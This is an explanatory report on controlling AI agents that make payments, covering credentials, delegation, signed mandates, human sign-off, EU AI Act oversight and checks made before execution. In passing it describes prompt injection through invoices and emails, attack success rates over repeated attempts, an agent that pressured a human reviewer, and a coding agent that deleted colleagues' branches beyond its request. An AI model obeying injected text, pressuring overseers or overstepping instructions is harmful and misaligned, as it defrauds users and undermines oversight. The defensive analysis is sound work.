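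Official bodies disagree about how much to hand over beyond that. The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would presumably rule out EUR 48,000 payments. IMDA is more permissive and suggests a human approval checkpoint before payments, so a company could use the agent as long as a person approved the transfer. Both documents are advisory. IMDA revised its framework after feedback from more than 60 companies, and the agencies draw on general security practice, but neither document reports a measured comparison of organisations that did and didn't follow such advice.

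### How software records an agent's authority

When payment software receives a tool call, it has to establish who is asking, on whose behalf and within what limits. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) uses the term *authenticated delegation* for an arrangement that lets an outside party, such as a bank, verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that the agent has the permissions it needs. The mechanism can resemble the one that lets a calendar application read a person's appointments after she clicks "allow", but agents need more care because they can do much more with the access than a calendar application can.

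#### An identity for the agent

The company starts by giving the agent its own identity. This consists of an entry in a register and a cryptographic key, a secret number that software uses to sign requests. The recipient can check the signature without learning the secret. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend separate keys for each agent, and a rule that denies access to any agent or key missing from the register. If several agents share a key, a thief who copies it can pass for any of them, and can keep doing so if the key never changes.

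If an agent uses its manager's login, the log attributes the agent's actions to the manager. A payment of EUR 48,000 that the agent made at 11.40 p.m., while the finance manager was asleep, would be recorded as hers. IMDA therefore recommends tying each agent's identity to whichever supervising agent, person or department answers for it, and recording the capacity in which the agent acts. Recording the capacity lets an auditor distinguish an invoice the agent paid under its standing instructions from one it paid because a clerk asked it to.

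#### Credentials for one task

Besides an identity, the agent needs a *credential*, a digital pass that the payment software accepts as proof of permission. The six agencies recommend credentials that cover only the resources and operations the job requires and expire when it is complete. For high-impact actions, they recommend issuing the credential just before use. In the payment case, the company's software could issue a pass at 11.40 p.m. that covers only this invoice and expires after five minutes, so it would be useless to anyone who stole it the next morning.

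The agencies also want software to check permission at every request, because an earlier approval may no longer be valid. They describe a customer-support agent that receives broad access at startup and includes a scheduling component that nobody has reviewed thoroughly. An attacker takes over the component, and the agent keeps using the approvals it saved at startup. The attacker then reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds.

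Checking every request makes the company depend on the system that issues and checks credentials. If that system fails at 11.55 p.m., the agent can't pay even an ordinary invoice before midnight. Payments should probably stop when the system fails, but a hospital or a power station might need a way to bypass the check in an emergency.

#### Spending and counterparty limits

A company that caps each payment an agent can make also needs a cap on the total over a day or a month. Otherwise, an agent with a limit of EUR 10,000 per payment could pay a EUR 48,000 invoice in five instalments of EUR 9,600.

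Even a daily cap can fail if two requests arrive together. Suppose the cap is EUR 100,000 and the company has already paid EUR 40,000. Two copies of the agent each ask to pay EUR 48,000. If the software checks both requests before it records either payment, each appears to fit within the remaining EUR 60,000, and the day's total reaches EUR 136,000. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a protocol that sets the amount aside before it issues a single-use credential. After the first request, only EUR 12,000 would be left for the second. The protocol also looks up an agent's authority in the same organisational record that governs human staff, so a company doesn't have to keep two sets of limits consistent.

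A limit on whom the agent may pay can identify recipients by name or by account number, and the choice can decide the payment case. If the approved list contains suppliers' names, the EUR 48,000 payment goes through because the supplier's name hasn't changed. If it contains account numbers, the software stops the payment. Many companies would probably describe either list as "approved suppliers only".

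Steps that are harmless on their own can be dangerous in combination. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes Bounded Agents, a system that keeps a history of each session and rejects prohibited combinations. A company could use it to stop an agent from editing a supplier's bank details and paying that supplier in the same session. It wouldn't help in the payment case, where someone else had changed the details hours earlier, unless the history also covered changes made by people.

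### When an agent passes work to another agent

Agents increasingly split a job among themselves. The accounts agent might have a currency agent convert euros into dollars, and the currency agent might use another agent to find the best rate. IMDA recommends that authority generally be non-transferable. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would prohibit unapproved delegation unless it has an explicit expiry time and a recorded chain of grants. An auditor could then trace a payment from the currency agent back through the accounts agent to the finance manager.

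Cryptography can stop authority from growing along the chain. Suppose the accounts agent has a credential with a limit of EUR 50,000 and gives the currency agent one with a limit of EUR 5,000. The currency agent can pass on a credential for EUR 1,000, but it can't produce a valid one for EUR 6,000. Engineers call this *attenuation*. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out, however, that a model may choose how much to pass on. If the accounts agent passes on its full EUR 50,000 limit for a EUR 300 job, the currency agent has far too much authority even though the cryptography has worked correctly.

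Attenuation also doesn't restrict requests sent to a more powerful agent. A clerk who may approve EUR 5,000 could ask the accounts agent, which may pay EUR 50,000, to settle a EUR 30,000 invoice. IMDA's rule of thumb is that people shouldn't be able to give an agent more permission than they have themselves. To apply it here, the payment software has to check the clerk's limit as well as the agent's, so the request has to record who made it. SAGA, a separate system also covered in the survey, distinguishes permission to contact an agent from authorisation of the requests that follow. The clerk could then contact the accounts agent, but each request would still need its own authorisation.

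Institutions also need a way to withdraw authority. Short-lived credentials expire on their own, and removing an agent from the register stops it from obtaining new ones. Withdrawal is harder when departments share an agent. If the treasury withdraws its authorisation for the currency agent, the purchasing department may still need the agent. According to the survey, a design called VERA records authorisations as a network of links and cuts only the link in question, so the shared agent keeps working while at least one independent route of authorisation remains. But if purchasing got its authority from the treasury, its route isn't independent, and the company must have recorded that dependence correctly.

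IMDA acknowledges that many existing identity systems use fixed permissions and assume one individual per login, which causes trouble when an agent serves several people with different rights or creates further agents. The pharmaceutical company MSD, one of the case studies in IMDA's framework, avoids part of the problem by confining agents built into a vendor's software to that vendor's platform by default. MSD gives up some convenience but has fewer chains of authority to trace.

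### Signed mandates for payments

A bank or shop outside the company can't inspect the company's register or internal rules, so it needs evidence it can check for itself. A *mandate*, a signed, machine-readable record of what somebody authorised, is meant to provide that evidence. Google designed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to create mandates for purchases by agents, and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards (Google, *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). The details may change, because the alliance set up two technical groups in April 2026 to work on agents' authentication and payments (PPC Land, *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*, 2026).

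AP2 uses separate mandates for the purchase (a *checkout mandate*) and the payment (a *payment mandate*). Each can be open or closed. An *open* mandate contains the user's constraints, such as a budget and the payment methods the agent may use. A *closed* mandate authorises one finalised transaction for a specific amount.

Suppose an office manager wants a printer. If she is at her desk, she sees the final order and approves the purchase and the payment herself, a mode AP2 calls "human present". If she is going on holiday, she can instead approve open mandates for a printer costing up to EUR 400. When the agent finds one for EUR 380, it assembles the closed mandates and approves them on her behalf. The payment processor then accepts or rejects the payment and returns a signed receipt.

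The shop signs too, at least if it uses UCP, a related commerce standard from Google. UCP requires the checkout mandate to contain the shop's full terms and the shop's signature, and the signature on the mandate covers both. Neither the shop nor the buyer can later claim to have agreed to a different price for the printer.

Businesses that check mandates always receive closed ones, whichever mode the agent used, so a closed mandate for a EUR 380 printer does not prove that a person ever saw that printer. Anyone investigating a dispute also needs the open mandate to find out what the manager approved before she left.

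A genuine mandate can also cause problems if somebody presents it twice, which engineers call a *replay*. *Provable Authority* describes how Lan and colleagues extend AP2 to tie a mandate to the circumstances in which the agent uses it and to prevent its reuse.

### What a valid mandate proves

AP2 handles purchases from merchants, so a bank transfer for an invoice would probably need a different system. Suppose the company in the payment case uses the same kind of signed record. In January the finance manager signed an open mandate for approved invoices of up to EUR 50,000 each from listed suppliers. Tonight the agent prepares a closed mandate for EUR 48,000, payable to the new account number. The agent's key is genuine, its credential is valid, the amount is under the cap, the supplier is on the list and the record is intact, so the software sends the money to a fraudster.

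| Question | What the valid mandate establishes |
|---|---|
| Who set the constraints? | The finance manager's key signed them, though someone else may have used the key |
| Was she entitled to set them? | Nothing. The answer is in the company's own rules |
| Has anyone altered them since? | No, because a change would invalidate the signature |
| Does the payment fit them? | Yes, as far as software can test them |
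| Does the account belong to the supplier? | Nothing. That takes a separate check on the content of the payment |
| Did she want this payment? | Only that she approved payments of this general kind in January |

Whether the company authorised the payment depends on how one reads the January mandate. The bank could argue that the manager permitted payments to listed suppliers without restricting the account number, so the company chose to accept whatever account was on record. The company could reply that she permitted payments to the supplier, which excludes a payment to a thief. Both readings are reasonable, and her signature is no help in choosing between them because it proves only that she signed those words.

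A more precise mandate could have avoided the dispute. If the manager had listed the suppliers' account numbers as well as their names, the software would have refused to pay the new account. But somebody must update such a mandate whenever a supplier really does change banks, and a fraudster may then try to deceive that person instead. Even a precise mandate can't anticipate everything. Companies know that a new account number is a danger, but an invoice for goods that never arrived could satisfy every constraint the manager thought to include.

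Good records can delay the discovery of a fraud. In the agencies' procurement scenario, nobody noticed the attacker's payments at first because the logs were in order. A signed mandate would make the EUR 48,000 payment look even more legitimate. An employee reviewing the previous night's payments would have little reason to question this one, unless the review showed that the account number was less than a day old.

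## Human sign-off: what an approval is worth

A mandate signed in January can't show whether the finance manager wants the payment that the agent proposes tonight, so institutions often have a person approve the agent's work as it goes along. *Sign-off* is a named person's approval of a plan, an action or a result, given before it takes effect. Requiring sign-off can stop a payment that the software's rules would allow, but only if the person notices what is wrong and is willing to refuse.

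### Approving a plan, an action or a result

The finance manager in the payment case could have signed off at several points. At five in the afternoon, the agent could have shown her its plan to pay 14 approved invoices before midnight, and she would have recognised every supplier and amount. If she had been awake at 11.40 p.m., the software could have asked her to approve a single action, the transfer of EUR 48,000 to a particular account. Or the agent could have given her a result to approve, a file of the night's payments that she could check at seven and release at eight, but waiting for her approval would have cost the company its discount.

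| She approves | What she can judge | What she can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A plan | Whether the goal and the main steps make sense | Anything the agent discovers or decides later |
| An action | One amount, one account, one moment | How the step fits with earlier ones, especially if she answers many requests |
| A result | The finished work as a whole | Details in a long file, and side effects of steps the agent has already taken |

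An approved plan rarely settles what the agent may do at each step. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a program's code). The agent searched for matching branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them. It treated the request as approval for a deletion that would affect the user's colleagues, although he may have meant only the copies on his own machine.

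Being able to interrupt an agent is different from approving what it does. If a manager has a stop button and doesn't press it, an auditor can't conclude that she approved the agent's actions, because she may not have been watching. Some experienced users nevertheless prefer to supervise this way. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which reports on Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, new users of the coding agent Claude Code let it run without step-by-step approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users do so more often. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* emphasises that experienced users also interrupt more often, though The Decoder considers the difference small.

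That is a reasonable way to supervise code edits, because a programmer can usually restore the earlier version. It works badly for payments, because a stop button can prevent the EUR 48,000 payment only if somebody presses it before the bank receives the request, and nobody is watching in that case.

### What a signature commits the signer to

Some professions treat a signature as a promise that the signer has checked the document. In US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry into its claims. Judges have fined lawyers for filing chatbot-written text that cited non-existent cases. Blaming the software is no defence, because a lawyer who signs a filing adopts its contents as her own.

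The Australian tax office, by contrast, could disown the letter that Celantano sent to Pintarich without reading it, so Pintarich bore the consequences. When a lawyer signs a court filing without reading it, the lawyer bears the consequences, because courts need to rely on what lawyers file.

A company that introduces sign-off for an agent can decide what an approval means, and it should write the definition down. Suppose the screen shows the EUR 48,000 payment above a button marked "Approve". The manager may think she is confirming that the company owes the money and assume that purchasing verified the account, while purchasing may assume that she did. A button marked "I have confirmed this account number with the supplier" would remove the ambiguity and make it harder to approve the payment without checking the account.

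Nobody can check everything they sign. A reasonable inquiry does not require certainty, and a finance director who approves thousands of payments a year has to rely on other people to match the invoices. Her approval is still useful if it covers one or two stated facts that she is well placed to check, and other controls cover the rest.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. These include the uses listed in its Annex III, such as remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces), and certain products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. An agent that assesses people's claims for public benefits is more likely to count as high-risk than one that pays a company's invoices, which presumably falls in neither group.

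The European Commission's *Article 14*, a page of its online edition of the Act, contains the duties on design. A provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context, and the provider either builds them in or identifies measures for the deployer to carry out. The people assigned to oversight must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

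- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system safely to a halt with a stop button or something similar.

On this wording, most high-risk systems don't need a person to approve each output, and a power to override or stop the system may be enough. The exception is remote biometric identification, where the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement doesn't apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

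The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months in most cases, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk of the kind the Act defines. Neither article specifies how much time a reviewer should have for each decision or what share of errors she should catch. "Necessary support" arguably includes time, but the duty concerning automation bias requires only that overseers can remain aware of the bias, which does not guarantee that they will avoid it.

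None of this applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the starting date for both articles to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. A high-risk system already in use by the relevant date generally comes under the duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

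### How often people approve, and what they miss

Researchers studied automation bias well before there were AI agents. Shi and DiFranzo cite a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues, which showed that people may accept an AI recommendation when checking it takes more effort than relying on it. Agents add to that effort by requesting approval often. Claude Code, for instance, can prompt a developer for approval before it runs a command, and the developer may see dozens or hundreds of these prompts a day.

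Claude Code users approve nearly all permission requests. Anthropic first reported an approval rate of 93 per cent, and later gave 97 per cent in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate is weak evidence for the company's suggestion that many users click through by reflex. If 5 requests in 1,000 are dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5 per cent of all requests and a reviewer who never looks approves 100 per cent. Telling the two reviewers apart requires knowing which requests were dangerous.

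Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous command when asked to approve it. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6 per cent of the time. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

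Those rates come from coding, but they show how much the value of a check can depend on the reviewer's workload. In the earlier calculation, a EUR 15 check on a EUR 48,000 payment had to catch at least 6.25 per cent of errors to pay for itself. A reviewer who catches 17 per cent exceeds that minimum but falls below it fifty requests later.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than developers whose own files were at risk. But people often take more care when they know they are being evaluated, and a clearly dangerous command is easier to spot than a false account number, which looks like any other. No testers reviewed commands from a human colleague, so the study can't separate automation bias from the boredom of answering any question fifty times. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, which matters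 because a reviewer who refused every command would also catch all the dangerous ones.

Some evidence from real use also suggests that dangerous actions get past human approvers. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Among flagged sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3 per cent contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was about as serious as deleting rows from a live database, or worse. The sample included only flagged sessions, so the figure doesn't show how common such failures are overall.

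Anthropic had a commercial reason to present manual approval unfavourably, because it published these results while replacing most permission requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89 per cent of the planted commands. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. That advice is compatible with the test, which examined how people review routine requests. A person who sets aside ten minutes for one important change may do far better.

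Many users have also stopped seeing the requests. Anthropic found that 62 per cent had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for the tool that runs commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. A company that relies on sign-off therefore has to decide who may disable it. If employees who find the requests annoying can turn them off, the company may wrongly believe that people are still approving the agent's actions.

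### When output grows faster than reviewing time

Software companies have kept detailed records of human approval for years, because programmers usually submit their work as a *pull request*, a proposed change that colleagues can inspect before it joins the main version of the program. Colleagues who approve a pull request are approving the result of the work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of merged (accepted) pull requests per engineer within a year.

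By April 2026 the company had met its goal, and AI had written about 90 per cent of the pull requests. The total number of pull requests had roughly tripled since early 2025, while the number of reviewers had grown by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
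| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This is what one would expect if reviewers had a fixed amount of time for careful reading and approved the extra work quickly. However, a silent approval isn't necessarily careless, since a good change may need no comment.

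Yet the usual signs of trouble didn't appear. He and colleagues call the merge rate "essentially flat", although the share of pull requests that failed to merge rose from 9 to 15 per cent. The share of *reverts*, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the company's code.

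These measures reveal little about the errors that reviewers missed. A careless reviewer merges bad changes as readily as good ones, so the merge rate can hold steady while reviewing gets worse. A revert happens only when somebody notices a fault and chooses to undo the change. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. They interpret the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and the data support that interpretation.

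There are at least two more encouraging explanations for why reverts stayed flat. The AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or the human reviews that disappeared may never have caught much. The study can't show whether either is true or whether hidden faults are building up. A company deciding whether to keep human approval would need to know, because the first two explanations would justify dropping some reviews, but a buildup of hidden faults would not.

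When He and colleagues compared pull requests at this company by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as others to receive a human review. They attracted about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer from first review to merge. The decline in human review therefore seems to come more from the volume of work than from special trust in AI.

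Evidence from public code repositories is similar but less consistent. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very active people produced it. Among "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell below 30 per cent. It was only about 50 per cent in early 2024, so their low rate partly predates the agents. Human comments per thousand lines of code also declined, which may mean that reviewers were paying less attention.

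*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source changes made jointly by people and AI closed without any explicit review. When working with AI, contributors with little ownership of the code, who presumably knew it least, received faster approval and less scrutiny than core members. The pattern was the reverse for changes that people wrote alone. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster on average than human ones, but those from four of the five agents attracted more comments. The faster agents may have had easier tasks. None of these studies planted errors, so they could not measure how many faults reviewers missed.

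### When oversight protects the wrong party

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He contends that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these rules expect, and that the promise of oversight makes a flawed system look acceptable. For example, an agency that could not defend letting software refuse benefits can defend software that "supports" an official, even if the official nearly always agrees with it. Green would require institutions to justify using a system at all, and to show evidence that the planned oversight works, before they adopt it.

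For example, suppose a company lets its agent make payments of up to EUR 10,000 without approval. If 0.5 per cent of payments are wrong and the full amount of a wrong payment is lost, the expected loss on the largest permitted payment is EUR 50. The company then adds sign-off and, feeling safer, raises the limit to EUR 50,000. If its approvers catch 13.6 per cent of errors, as the testers did, the expected loss on the largest payment rises to EUR 216, because the higher limit adds more risk than the approvals remove.

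An imperfect reviewer is still better than none if the limit on the system's use is fixed. Green's criticism applies where the promise of human review led the institution to use the system, or to use it less cautiously. Minutes or budget papers may be better evidence of that than any experiment on reviewers. A drawback of his proposal is that an institution may be unable to collect good evidence on oversight until it has run the system for a while, though it can start with a small trial or with planted errors.

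Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a situation in which a human operator takes the blame for a failure in a system they barely controlled. This protects the system and those who built it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. If the finance manager had approved the EUR 48,000 on her phone at 11.45 p.m., the log would contain her name but no record that the vendor's screen left out the age of the account number, or that her employer had sent her 60 other requests that day.

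Sometimes the approver does deserve the blame. If the screen had prominently shown that the account was new and unconfirmed, and she had been free to wait, the decision to pay would have been largely hers. A company can use the qualities Article 26 requires of an overseer as a rough test of blame, even where the Act doesn't apply. It can ask whether she knew how such frauds work, whether she could refuse without getting into trouble, and whether she had the time and information to check the payment. If the answer to any of these is no, punishing her will do little to prevent the next false payment.

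### Making review real

An approver needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent. The accounts agent might describe a payment as "approved invoice, known supplier, discount expires at midnight", which is all true but omits that someone changed the supplier's account number at 9.14 that morning. The payment software could show the manager this change by taking the account number's history directly from the supplier's record. If she phones the supplier to check, she should use the phone number from an old contract, since whoever changed the bank details may also have changed the phone number on the record.

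Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop depends on what the human is shown*, also calls for independent context, and reports that the UK AI Security Institute disclosed a 2026 test in which an agent pressured a human reviewer, who refused. Shi and DiFranzo warn that the system that took an action may also write the explanation used to justify it. Only 4 of the 63 public documents they examined made it clear that whatever checked an agent's work was independent of the agent.

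Anthropic has tested a version of this idea with an automatic checker that receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations or the data its tools returned. When the engineers gave the checker those as well, it performed worse on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. They think the shorter record was easier to read and left less room for the agent's account to influence the verdict. This was a small set of cases, and a model may be influenced by different things than a person. A human approver also often needs data that the checker can do without, such as the date of the change.

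A second approver can help if she works separately. If two people each catch 13.6 per cent of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch about 25 per cent. But their mistakes are likely to be related, because both look at the same screen and each may expect the other to be careful. The AI Act's rule on biometric matches requires two people to verify each match separately, which at least rules out the second person signing just because the first person did.

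Planted errors can show whether these measures work. The payment software can occasionally present a false payment that it will never execute, and record whether the approver stops it. Anthropic's study used this method, and a company can use it on its own staff with the kinds of fraud it faces. If the company plants 20 false payments in a year and the approver stops 16, the best estimate is that she catches 80 per cent, but the true figure could plausibly be from about 56 to 94 per cent. That is precise enough to distinguish her from someone who approves everything. The result covers only the kinds of error the company planted, and staff who expect tests may look for the test cases rather than for fraud. Punishing individual misses would be unwise, because approvers could protect themselves by holding every payment.

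Approvers also need time, and the simplest way to give them more is to ask for fewer approvals. If the company makes 10,000 payments a year and a proper check takes ten minutes, checking them all would take about 1,670 hours, roughly a full-time job. If 100 of those payments go to recently changed accounts, checking only those would take about 17 hours.

The evidence from agents is consistent with asking for approval less often, but it doesn't come from a randomised trial. Anthropic's testers caught more problems early in a session than late, but nobody assigned them to handle few or many requests. Users of Claude Code reject 39 per cent of the plans it shows them and only 3 per cent of its requests to take single actions. They evidently pay more attention to plans, but they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39 per cent isn't a rate of errors caught. A better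 test would randomly assign approvers to many small requests or a few important ones, plant the same errors in both groups, and count the losses from actions no longer sent to a person for approval.

Those losses could be large, because the rule would send the finance manager only payments to changed accounts. She would see the EUR 48,000 payment and have ten minutes to phone the supplier. But if a supplier whose bank details hadn't changed in years sent an invoice for goods that never arrived, she wouldn't see it.

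## Verification before execution

*Verification* is a check, made before execution, that a particular action meets stated conditions. For example, a program might compare the account number on tonight's transfer with a list of confirmed numbers and block the transfer if it finds no match. Software can check every payment this way, including the ones that never reach the finance manager.

*Validation* tests how well a system performs over a class of cases. A company that runs 1,000 old invoices through its agent learns how often the agent makes mistakes, but not whether tonight's payment is wrong. *Monitoring* means watching the agent while it works, for example with an alarm that sounds as the money leaves. This becomes verification only if the company holds the payment until it has the result.

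An *audit* examines actions after they happen. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) proposes software that records an agent's every action in a log the agent can't alter. Such a log could prove that the company paid a thief, but only after the money had gone. *Faramesh* (2026) argues that ordinary logs aren't even enough to reconstruct why software permitted an action.

### What a check can be about

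Checks differ in what they examine, and a payment can pass several of them and still be wrong.

| Question | In the payment case | Where the answer lies |
|---|---|---|
| Is the act within the agent's authority? | Is the amount under the cap and the supplier on the list? | In the company's own decisions |
| Are the facts it rests on true? | Does the new account belong to the supplier? | Outside the agent, and often outside the company |
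| What will it change? | Will it make one transfer and one ledger entry, and nothing else? | In the systems that carry it out |
| Does it break a rule? | Has the company already paid this invoice? Is the payee under sanctions? | In law, policy and past records |

If the new bank details are false, the EUR 48,000 payment would fail only a check of the facts. A company could run dozens of checks on authority, effects and rules without finding the problem.

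### A fixed rule outside the model

The simplest mechanism is a rule in the payment software that tests each tool call before the software carries it out. *LivePI* (2026) describes a check of this kind that allows the call, blocks it, or holds it until a person approves. Such a check could hold a call if the account number is less than 30 days old.

Placing the rule outside the model matters most when somebody tries to mislead the agent. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in an email, invoice or web page that the agent will read, hoping the model will follow them. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) compares defences in a simulation. Without a defence, a single disguised attempt succeeded 62.8 per cent of the time. Marking the untrusted text and adding a detector cut this to 6.6 per cent, but an attacker allowed up to 25 attempts always got through.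 A fuller set of rules enforced in code reduced the average severity of the worst action in such a series of attempts from 6.69 to 0.23 on a ten-point scale.

The simulation assumed that the model's own defences weaken with repeated attempts, so part of that contrast results from the assumption. A list of permitted tools also did little by itself, leaving the average severity at 5.54. This is to be expected because an accounts agent needs the payment tool for its ordinary work, so a useful rule must also cover the amount and the payee.

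GOLDAi's *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, argues more broadly that a model may propose an action, but the institution should authorise it through a separate, governed decision. Having a second AI monitor the first isn't enough, because monitoring doesn't establish what entitled the agent to act. The accompanying working paper discloses that its author founded the company, whose prototype implements parts of the proposal, and has applied for a patent. It doesn't compare the proposal with other approaches. The argument is sound on authority, but a properly authorised payment can still go to the wrong account.

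### A trial run

A trial run shows what an action will change before the change becomes permanent. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, built a system called EffectMatch and illustrate it with an invoice numbered 4711. An application approves changing the invoice's status from "pending" to "paid". The database also contains a trigger, a small program that runs automatically after certain changes, and this one adds a notification that nobody approved. EffectMatch handles the update as follows:

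1. The application lists the changes it approves, before the agent's command runs.
2. The command runs inside a *transaction*, a mode in which a database makes changes provisionally.
3. The software records everything that changed, including the trigger's notification.
4. It compares the two lists. If they match, it makes the changes permanent, and if they differ, it discards all of them.

The command would have reported success, so a system that looked only for errors would have missed the notification. Zhang and colleagues tested this difference on twelve shopping, customer-support and travel tasks, planting faults such as missing, duplicated or altered entries. EffectMatch rejected all 117 runs that ended in a wrong result and accepted all 36 runs without a fault. It also accepted 27 runs in which a duplicated step did no harm. A simpler method discarded changes only when a tool reported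 an error. It blocked 12 of those 27 runs and accepted all nine runs in which the duplication caused a wrong result.

The researchers chose the faults, and someone had to specify the correct outcome of each task beforehand. The correct outcome is easy to specify for "mark invoice 4711 as paid" and much harder for "sort out this customer's complaint".

A bank transfer usually can't be made provisionally. For remote services, EffectMatch can restrict the request beforehand and check for evidence of the result afterwards, but it can't take the money back. If the bank's reply gets lost, the company doesn't know whether it has paid. EffectMatch then records the outcome as uncertain and blocks an automatic retry, because a retry might pay the supplier twice.

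In the payment case, the company could rehearse the entry in its own ledger. The rehearsal would show one payment of EUR 48,000 to the account on file, as the agent intended, so the company would find nothing wrong.

### Independent attestation

Facts about the outside world need a source outside the agent. An *attestation* is a signed statement from such a source that one particular condition holds. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, takes the idea from older institutions. A doctor's reasoning is her own business, but a pharmacy will not dispense a controlled drug on her word alone. In his design, the agent plans freely but can't carry out high-risk actions. It can only collect evidence and hand it in. His example is an agent that wants to prescribe a controlled drug:

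1. The agent declares what it wants to do. A central service, the hub, issues a random identifier for this request and lists the evidence it requires.
2. The agent contacts the patient-record system, a drug-interaction service and a register of prescribing licences. Each checks its own facts and signs the answer, together with the identifier and an expiry time.
3. The agent submits the answers. The hub checks that they are all present, genuine, in date and issued for this request, and then applies a fixed policy. The patient must be at least 18, the interaction service must have cleared the drug, and the licence must be valid and cover drugs of this class.
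4. If every condition holds, the hub carries out the action or gives the agent a narrow credential for it. Otherwise it refuses. It records the decision and the evidence either way.

The agent can't forge an answer because it doesn't have the sources' signing keys, and it can't reuse an earlier answer because the identifier has changed. An outsider can later apply the same policy to the same evidence and should reach the same decision.

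Salfeld-Nebgen has published a working prototype but no measurements, so it isn't known how many proper prescriptions the hub would delay or refuse. He acknowledges that a signature shows only what a source stated. If the patient-record system has the wrong age, the hub will receive the wrong age with a valid signature. Collecting several answers also takes time and engineering work, which he considers justified for high-stakes actions but perhaps not for routine ones.

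The accounts department's equivalent of the licence register might be a bank that can confirm an account holder's name. The purchasing system could show that the goods arrived, and a colleague could confirm that she phoned the supplier. The supplier's record is a poor source for the disputed fact because it shows only that it contains the new account number, which everyone already knows.

### Review by a second model

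Some conditions are hard to write as code. An experienced clerk may notice that an invoice looks odd without being able to list all the reasons. A second language model can attempt that kind of judgement.

*PlanGuard* (2026) adds two model calls. The first, a planner, sees only the user's instruction and works out what the agent should do. The second, a verifier, checks the action the agent proposes. A malicious invoice can't mislead the planner because the planner never reads it. But *PlanGuard* acknowledges that this isolation leaves a gap when the right details depend on outside information. For example, the instruction "pay approved invoices" contains no account numbers, so the planner can't tell whether the account number in a proposed payment is correct.

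Giving the reviewer more to read brings back the risk that someone wrote the material to mislead it. Anthropic's automatic checker involves a similar trade-off, and it worked better without the agent's explanations.

A model's verdict is also a prediction and may vary between runs, so the company can let the second model hold payments but never release them. A mistaken hold then costs at most the discount. This fails if the second model holds so many payments that staff start releasing them without checking.

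### Keeping untrusted text away from the plan

The mechanisms described so far examine an action after the agent has proposed it. Other designs limit how outside text can affect the proposal. The best known is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it divides the work between two models. One sees the user's request but no outside text, and writes the whole plan as a short program. The other reads emails, web pages and documents but has no access to tools. An invoice that contains the words "also send the customer list to this address" can't add that step, because the model that reads the invoice doesn't write the plan.

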